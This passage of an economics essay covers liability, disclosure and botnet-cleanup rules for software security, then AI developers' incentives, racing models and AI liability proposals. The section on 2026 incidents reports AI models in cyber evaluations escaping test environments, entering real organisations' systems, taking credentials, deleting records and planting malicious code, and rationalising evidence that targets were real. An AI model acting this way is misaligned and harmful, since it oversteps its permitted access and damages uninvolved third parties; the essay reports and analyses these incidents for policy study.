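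Some small developers think the cost is too high. Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes one who calls the coming requirements "extremely heavy" and complains that the five years of support start again whenever somebody buys a version of an app. But the Act lets a maker support only the newest version if customers can upgrade without paying for it or for changes to their equipment. It also largely exempts free software that nobody sells, which addresses part of Moore's worry about volunteers.

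A separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, deals with compensation. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. It treats software as a product, and victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A missing security update can count as a defect. The maker remains liable when a hacker helped cause the damage, but a court can reduce the payment if the victim carelessly failed to install an available update.

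The Directive avoids the gap that Musser found, since it applies to bugs whether or not an attacker uses them. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of personal files. Someone could claim if a faulty update destroyed their family photographs. Under the Directive, an airline could not recover the profit it lost when its computers crashed, nor could a shop that a botnet knocked offline.

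Britain's rules are narrower. Since 29 April 2024, they have barred makers of connected consumer products from giving every device the same easily guessed password. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum period, so a maker may commit to a very short one if it discloses it. The password rule, by contrast, protects other people even when buyers don't care about security. Mirai used factory-set passwords to take over the devices it used against Dyn.

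| Rules | What firms must do | How the rules are enforced | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Design products securely and fix flaws | Fines and orders from regulators | Reporting duties apply; most other duties start on 11 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensate individuals for harm from defects | Lawsuits | Covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 |
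| UK product security rules | Avoid shared default passwords; state how long updates last | Fines and orders from a regulator | In force since April 2024 |
| US plan of 2023 | Take reasonable care or face liability | Lawsuits, with an exemption for good practice | Never became federal law |

In March 2023 the Biden administration said it would work with Congress to make software vendors liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions. A safe harbour, based partly on a government guide to secure development, would protect vendors from lawsuits if they developed their products securely. Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* objected that the government would in effect be telling people how to write code, which might be unconstitutional. A post on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, argued that victims could already sue and that a vendor should not bear all the blame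 if a customer had ignored its patch.

The plan needed an act of Congress, but Congress did not pass one. The federal government had also used its power as a customer to ask suppliers for proof that they developed software securely, but in June 2025 President Trump removed much of a Biden order that would have tightened those demands. Some states have acted alone. California, for instance, has required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020.

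It is too early to say whether the European rules reduce attacks, because the main product duties have not begun. Europe's choice fits the model by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, since few owners of a baby monitor can secure it better than its maker.

### Making firms admit to breaches

Disclosure is a lighter remedy that has worked for pollution. A 1986 law requires American factories to publish how much of each toxic chemical they release. Moore cites evidence that releases fell as a result, although the law set no limit on them. A factory's neighbours, customers and investors could see the figures, and managers did not want their factory to top the list.

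In 2002 California passed the first law requiring firms to tell people when their personal data had been stolen, and every other American state eventually did the same. Because the states acted in different years, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare changes in identity theft in states where a law had just started with changes in states that did not yet have one. Using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, they estimated in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

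The benefit is modest, and the estimate is somewhat fragile. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Many victims never complain to the Commission, and a new law might prompt more of them to do so, which would hide part of any improvement. The study also doesn't show whether identity theft fell because firms guarded data better or because people who received a letter watched their accounts more closely.

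Moore reports that the laws made firms more aware of the risk and led them to spend more on precautions such as encrypting hard drives. Many of the laws exempt encrypted data, so a company that loses an encrypted laptop often doesn't have to tell anybody. This gives firms a strong reason to buy encryption, though perhaps not to do much else. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker studied American hospitals in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011) and found no fall in publicised data losses where hospitals used encryption, while losses from internal fraud and missing equipment rose. Staff may have become less careful once they thought the data was safe, and encryption does little to stop an employee who has the password.

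Breach letters go to the people whose data a firm has lost, but other firms need news of attacks that could also hit them. In Moore's example, a power company hides an intrusion into its control system, and other power companies then underestimate the danger to theirs. Industry groups share such news voluntarily, but much of it stays secret, and competitors often withhold useful information.

The Cyber Resilience Act makes some of this sharing compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are already using, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency (Ravia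 and Hammer, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, 2026). They do not go straight to the public, and the European Commission says the national team can, in exceptional cases, delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries.

Secrecy makes more sense for software flaws than for toxic chemicals, because publishing a flaw can lead to more attacks, whereas publishing a factory's emissions does not increase them. Camp describes a study that set up computers as bait and counted the attacks on them. When a flaw that was already known informally was formally published, attacks using it rose by about one every four days on each machine. When a patch accompanied the announcement, the increase was only about one every fifty days. A rule that forced software makers to publish flaws before they could fix them might therefore add to the harm.

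### Cleaning up through internet providers

A botnet's traffic passes through the networks of the hijacked machines' internet providers. These providers did not create the flaw, but they can often see which customers' machines are infected and can cut them off. The legal scholars Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner therefore argued that providers should be liable for some of the damage. In their view, the law should hold a third party liable when it cannot reach the wrongdoer, the people involved cannot easily settle the matter by contract, and the third party is well placed to prevent the harm. The United States took a similar approach to online gambling in 2006, when Congress made payment companies block the transactions. Moore writes that gambling sites then lost the card payments they depended on.

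Dourado thinks liability is unnecessary because providers already police one another. Michel van Eeten and Johannes Bauer interviewed providers' security staff and found that they belonged to informal networks of trusted contacts. If one provider's customers sent spam or attacks, another provider would call and expect it to act. A provider that did nothing risked having its email blocked by the others, and getting off a blacklist takes staff time. Dourado compares this to communities that manage shared irrigation systems, forests and fisheries without outside enforcement, and warns that lawsuits would turn cooperating providers into opponents.

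Van Eeten and Bauer themselves were less optimistic, concluding from the same interviews that much of the damage remained an externality. They quoted a House of Lords committee's observation that providers could easily disconnect infected machines but had a reason not to, because disconnected customers call the helpline and answering those calls costs the provider money.

Later measurements also count against the idea that informal pressure is enough. In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (2010), van Eeten and colleagues located infected machines by tracing billions of spam messages to their source. About half of the world's infected machines were on the networks of 50 providers, out of tens of thousands. These were mostly large, well-known companies, which informal pressure should have been able to reach. Some concentration is inevitable because big providers have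 more customers. But providers of similar size had very different numbers of infections, so at least some could have done much better.

This concentration helps a regulator, because 50 companies are far easier to deal with than millions of computer owners. Similarly, a few power stations are easier to inspect than every chimney in a city.

Dourado also suggests that the target of an attack may be the least-cost avoider. When attackers flooded a Georgian newspaper's website during the war of 2008, the paper moved to Google's blogging service, which could absorb the traffic. Moving to a larger service is good advice for a small site, but Dyn was itself a large, shared service, and the Mirai attack of 2016 still made famous websites hard to reach. Some of those sites could have protected themselves fairly cheaply by using a second company alongside Dyn, which supports part of Dourado's argument.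 But the attack also harmed people who had no such choice, including the sites' users.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, have tried to organise the clean-up through programmes in which internet providers warned customers about infections and a national centre offered help or tools. Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten tested the results in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), using Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of Windows computers. Six years after defenders had cut the worm off from its makers, nearly a million machines were still infected, and countries with a national centre had not cleaned up visibly faster than others. Conficker is a hard test, though, because providers may have seen little point in removing a worm that nobody controlled any longer.

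The evidence for quarantine is much better. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Orçun Çetin and colleagues worked with a medium-sized internet provider to study 220 customers whose devices were infected with Mirai. They randomly assigned customers to groups. The provider put one group in a "walled garden", where customers can open only a few websites and a page explaining how to remove the infection. It emailed another group and did not notify a third.

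Within 14 days, 92 per cent of the quarantined infections were gone. Emailed warnings made no detectable difference. Among customers who received no warning, both in the trial and on two other networks, between 58 and 74 per cent of infections also disappeared. Mirai is stored only in a device's temporary memory, so switching a camera off and on removes it, but the camera can be infected again if the password stays the same. Only 5 per cent of the customers who had got rid of it were infected again in the next five months, and the researchers could not fully explain why so few were.

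In these results, quarantining 100 infected customers cleans up between 18 and 34 devices that would otherwise still be infected two weeks later. If each quarantine cost the provider $20 in helpline calls and staff time, the total would be $2,000, or about $60 to $110 for each additional clean device. That may well be worth paying to shrink a botnet, but the provider bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to websites that are not its customers. Çetin and colleagues expected weak incentives of this kind to keep quarantine from spreading.

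Moore proposed requiring providers to act on reports of infected customers, with a subsidy so that they would not pay the whole bill. The subsidy avoids much of Dourado's objection, since providers would have less reason to sue one another or to ignore a call from a competitor. It would pay the company best placed to clean up the infections, even though someone else caused them.

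## Do AI developers face the same incentives?

Companies that develop advanced AI also make decisions that could harm outsiders, possibly on a far larger scale than a camera maker's could. Writing for Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, Barnes (2024) compared them with chemical companies that pollute rivers and with large banks whose failure endangers the financial system. Barnes's *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI companies stand to earn enormous profits while "the costs these systems impose are borne by society at large". Competition makes this worse, because even a well-meaning company has less to spend on safety when it is trying to keep up with its rivals.

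Matthew Barnett disagreed in a comment on Barnes's post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that AI has externalities, as any technology does, but that if it threatened humanity's existence, its developers would be in danger too. It is therefore unclear whether rational, fully informed developers would have any reason to race dangerously. Barnett thinks the main problem is ignorance, since nobody can easily predict what widespread use of AI will do over several decades. A tax on AI development might correct an externality, but if the problem is ignorance, studying AI's likely effects makes more sense.

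### Bearing part of a loss

Barnett is right that a company's owners and staff would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, but they would bear only part of the loss. The paper mill similarly lost $10 on each tonne of waste it discharged and still ignored the $50 that others lost.

Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion could earn an extra $5 billion by releasing a model before it has finished testing, but the release might cause a catastrophe that destroys the company and costs everyone else $100 trillion. If the company counts only its own money, it will accept any risk of catastrophe below 1 per cent. The early release is worthwhile for society only if the risk is below about 1 in 20,000, leaving aside any benefit to customers. Between those two levels, the company would knowingly take a risk that everyone else would want it to avoid. Managers who fear for their own lives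 might be more cautious, but they would still be ignoring the harm to the other eight billion people.

Barnett's argument works best for large risks. If the company knew that the risk was 5 per cent, it would expect to lose $25 billion and would wait. If it mistakenly believed the risk was 0.1 per cent, it would go ahead, and better information would be enough to stop it. However, a company has to pay for that information, and a company that would bear only a two-hundredth of a loss has too little reason to find out how likely the loss is. Externalities can therefore cause some of the ignorance that worries Barnett.

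### Racing with open eyes

Competition can make a company accept much larger risks. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects that reaching AGI would leave it worse off.

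This can happen because a firm that stays out of the race can still be harmed by a catastrophe that another firm causes. Suppose a firm would lose $100 billion in a catastrophe and gain $200 billion if it won the race safely. If it stays out, there is a 50 per cent chance that its rivals cause a catastrophe, so it expects to lose $50 billion. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 51 per cent, but the firm has a one in ten chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss falls to about $41 billion, so it joins, even though it would lose nothing if nobody built AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result and calls these conditions the "suicide region".

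The example assumes that the other firms will race whatever this one does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that kind of assumption, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and is therefore not in a racer's interest. If the firm's withdrawal slowed enough rivals to cut the risk to 25 per cent, the firm would expect to lose only $25 billion and should stay out. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, their model also implies that rivals should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution.

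Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is less hopeful about acting alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs in the period after AI automates machine-learning engineering and before it surpasses top human scientists in every field. Slowing down gives safety research time to catch up, so each lab considers how much another month's delay must reduce the hazard to be worthwhile. The hazard roughly equals the chance of catastrophe when that chance is small.

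Under a rule that applied to all three labs, a month's delay would be justified if it reduced the hazard by 0.25 percentage points, because waiting a month makes future profits worth 0.25 per cent less. A lab that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the hazard, so the threshold rises to 0.75 points. The lab also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize for leadership, which adds 7.5 points. The threshold for a lab acting alone is therefore Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5.

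| Situation in Gan's model | Share of computing power spent on making AI more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Being faster does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

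The informed, rational developers Barnett describes still race in Gan's model. The prize matters more than the externality among the labs, although the labs go at full speed only when both are present. Gan's figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that speed. The model also leaves out everyone outside the industry. Even the common rule accounts only for what the labs themselves stand to lose, so the pace it sets may still be too fast for the public.

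Competition can also make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two companies that can each release a product now or test it privately first. A release shows whether the product is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it is not. Suppose releasing now loses a company $10 million on average because the product may be unsafe. If the first to release takes $12 million in profit from the other, both release now, so neither gets ahead and each loses $10 million on average.

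Suppose now that being first brings no advantage and that private tests reveal little. The two products are so similar that releasing one shows whether both are safe, and this knowledge is worth $8 million to each company. A single release would earn the companies $6 million in total, but the one that went first would lose $2 million while its rival gained $8 million, so both may wait. The example applies to a faulty chatbot that its maker can take offline, but not to a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.

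### AI models enter other companies' systems

In 2026 several AI models harmed outsiders directly. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its own records.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and the outside partner that built the exercises had mistakenly left a connection open, and three Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January.

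One Claude model attacked a company that happened to have the same name as a test's fictional target. It took passwords and other credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another put malicious code in a public software library for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, including one at a security company whose systems the model then entered. These organisations were third parties with no part in the tests. The two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic said it was working with them on repairs, but its July account did not mention compensation.

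Anthropic also bore costs. It stopped its cybersecurity tests, scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For incidents of this size, those costs may well have exceeded the victims' losses. But Anthropic incurred most of them because it chose to investigate, and a company that didn't would have avoided them.

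These cases partly support Barnett's view that ignorance is the main problem. Anthropic did not know about the open connection, and its pre-release checks had not revealed how badly the models might behave. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. In a later simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent.

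Better incentives might still have prevented the damage. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that the failures came from faulty test environments and that cybersecurity standards from several years earlier would have prevented them. Anthropic itself said that measures such as checking every internet connection beforehand could have helped. That check sounds as cheap as the second login step missing at Change Healthcare, but a company has less reason to make it if it does not expect to pay for damage to strangers. Closed environments would not solve everything, however. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a test where the model was meant to have internet access.

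Some people concerned with AI safety argue that the Hugging Face incident gave companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security. If so, donors achieve little by paying for work that companies would now do anyway. Anthropic has added monitoring and set requirements for the outside partners that test its models, which fits this argument, but fear of regulation or a sincere wish to avoid harm could also explain these steps.

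Commercial pressure also depends on incidents becoming public. Two of the victims learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic told them, and a company that expects to lose customers by disclosing an incident has a reason to keep quiet. Thallam suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents.

### Twice as many flaws

AI is also changing the cost of ordinary software security. Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that the main American database recorded 45,207 vulnerabilities between January and 27 July, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Oracle fixed 1,449 in its July update, compared with 309 in the same update a year earlier. Google fixed 433 in one update to its Chrome browser, compared with 11.

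Making vulnerabilities easier to find helps attackers as well as defenders. The average time attackers needed to exploit a vulnerability fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026, according to the security company Recorded Future. Yet the American government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used was not growing any faster. One likely reason is that vendors are finding many of the flaws first. Google's own staff and tools, for example, found 401 of the 433 flaws in Chrome.

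Vendors pay to find these flaws and write the patches, but operators pay to install them. In Hahn and Layne-Farrar's example, an administrator who read about 275 vulnerabilities and installed a patch for each would spend about 43 working days a year. If the database kept growing at the pace of early 2026, the same assumptions would give nearly 4,000 vulnerabilities and about 620 working days, or the work of two or three people. The actual workload would be smaller, since one update often fixes hundreds of flaws and AI can do some of the reading. But a hospital with one administrator would still have to choose which flaws to leave unpatched.

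Whether faster attacks or more numerous flaws do an organisation more harm depends on how quickly it installs patches. If an organisation takes 30 days to patch and attackers need an average of three days to exploit a flaw, it is exposed for 27 days. If attackers need only one day, it is exposed for 29 days, which is a much smaller change than doubling the number of flaws. A more careful organisation that patches within two days was safe on average when attackers needed three days, but is exposed for a day per flaw when they need only one.

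The most capable tools may not reach those who need them most. In *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Surnow notes that only about 50 organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos model in its first two months, and that the later expansion to about 200 still favoured large multinational companies. Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer most. As a remedy, AI companies or trusted third parties could scan a customer's systems without giving the customer the model.

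AI developers do not create the old flaws that their models find, so it would be odd to call them the polluters. Their models do leave everyone else less time to repair those flaws, but they also give defenders a better way to find them. Software vendors can now check their code cheaply before release, which makes them look even more like the least-cost avoiders.

Cheaper prevention does not correct the vendor's incentives, though. If every filter in the river example cost half as much, removing the fourth tonne would cost $45 and save $60 in total, so it would be worthwhile. The mill would still remove only the first tonne, because the second would cost it $15 and save it $10. Spending would fall further short of the best level than before.

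### Can developers pay too much?

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, explains why making an AI developer pay for all the damage that others do with its model could go too far, even though it seems to follow from Pigou's reasoning. Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) summarises a model in which attackers, defenders and ordinary customers all buy the same AI service. If liability raises the price, attackers and defenders both use the service less, which saves some wasted effort, but attackers succeed as often as before. Victims who expect compensation also spend less on their own defence, and some ordinary customers stop using the service.

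Suppose a million businesses use an AI service. For 800,000 of them, the service is worth $50 a year more than its price, and for the other 200,000 it is worth $20 more. Attackers use it to do $32 million of damage a year, and the provider cannot tell them apart from its other customers. If the provider were liable for all of this damage, it would have to charge $40 a year more, because the 200,000 businesses that value the service least would leave and the other 800,000 would have to cover the $32 million. The businesses that left would lose $4 million of benefit a year. The attackers would pay the extra $40, so the damage would stay the same.

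The answer changes if the provider can block attacks without hindering anyone else. Competition then gives each provider an incentive to remove its safeguards, and enough liability can prevent this. In Gans's model, liability is unnecessary if a rule requires every provider to have safeguards.

In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) considers a bank that gets a new model before attackers do and can use the time to repair its software. Greater liability for harm makes the bank repair more. But attackers who expect those repairs hurry to attack before they are made, so the extra defence can cost more than the harm it prevents. Partial liability may then be best, though full liability can be justified if defenders have a long enough head start.

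Choi and colleagues give a more general reason for partial liability. A company does not collect all the benefits of its product, so making it pay for all the harm can deter it from releases that would be worthwhile for society. Suppose a product would earn its maker $100 million and give customers another $300 million of benefit if it is safe, but do $800 million of harm if it is unsafe. Releasing it is worthwhile for society if the chance that it is unsafe is below one in three. Under full liability, the company releases it only if that chance is below one in nine. If the company instead pays for a quarter of the harm, matching its quarter of the benefit, it releases the product whenever the chance is below one in three.

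A court would struggle to measure what customers gain from an AI model, and strangers harmed by it would not care that somebody else had benefited. Choi and colleagues find that, with two competitors, even the right level of liability would not be enough on its own. A government would also have to reduce the advantage of being first, or regulate releases directly.

### Proposals for AI liability

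Gabriel Weil's 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making developers of advanced AI liable even when they were not careless, and requiring them to carry insurance. His *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) calls for legal changes that would make companies answer both for what their AI systems do and for catastrophic risks. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with him, *Liability for AI Harms*, presents liability as an alternative to safety standards that officials prescribe from a distance.

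Weil's most unusual idea deals with disasters too large for any company to pay for. Courts would add extra damages in smaller cases that might have turned out much worse. Suppose one kind of failure causes a thousand $10 million incidents for every $1 trillion disaster. Adding $1 billion to the damages for each smaller incident would make the company pay the disaster's full expected cost in advance, if it could afford to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also argues that well-designed liability can deter even threats to humanity's existence, because the same underlying failure causes both the smaller and the larger harms.

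Nobody knows the ratio of small incidents to disasters. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they would be a hundred times the compensation. Such penalties could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic searched its records for intrusions, which at least two of the victims had not noticed, and it might have searched less eagerly if each discovery could cost it $1 billion.

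*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when an AI company cannot pay all the damages it owes, the rest of the industry should pay the remainder. Suppose three companies can each pay $100 billion, and one of them causes $250 billion of damage. It pays $100 billion, and the other two pay $75 billion each. If that company cuts the chance of such a failure by one percentage point, its expected liability falls by $1 billion, just as it would without the scheme. But the expected liability of the other two now also falls, by $750 million each, so they have a reason to watch the company, share safety tools with it and press it to be careful.

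A company might take more risks if its rivals share the cost. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay only once the company at fault has run out of money, and that safer companies should pay smaller shares. The formula for these shares might use computing power, model size and AI revenue, but these measure how big a company is better than how careful it is. Rivals may also find it hard to inspect one another's secret work. And the pool might be far too small. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Friedman also accepts that the scheme would do little if courts rarely found AI companies liable.

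In autumn 2026 several American senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Surnow thinks liability for misuse is harder to justify if the government has set no rules on who may have the models. The intrusions during tests are a simpler case because the developers and their partners were running the models themselves.

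Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that relying on liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse when society depends on developers themselves to discover the dangers. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating the risks properly.

Checks of this kind might not slow the race. On 29 September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the accord not to change the pace of development, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. In Gan's model, even a rule that makes every lab devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, five times the usual share, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75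 to 54 per cent, because the labs respond to the extra safety by racing harder.
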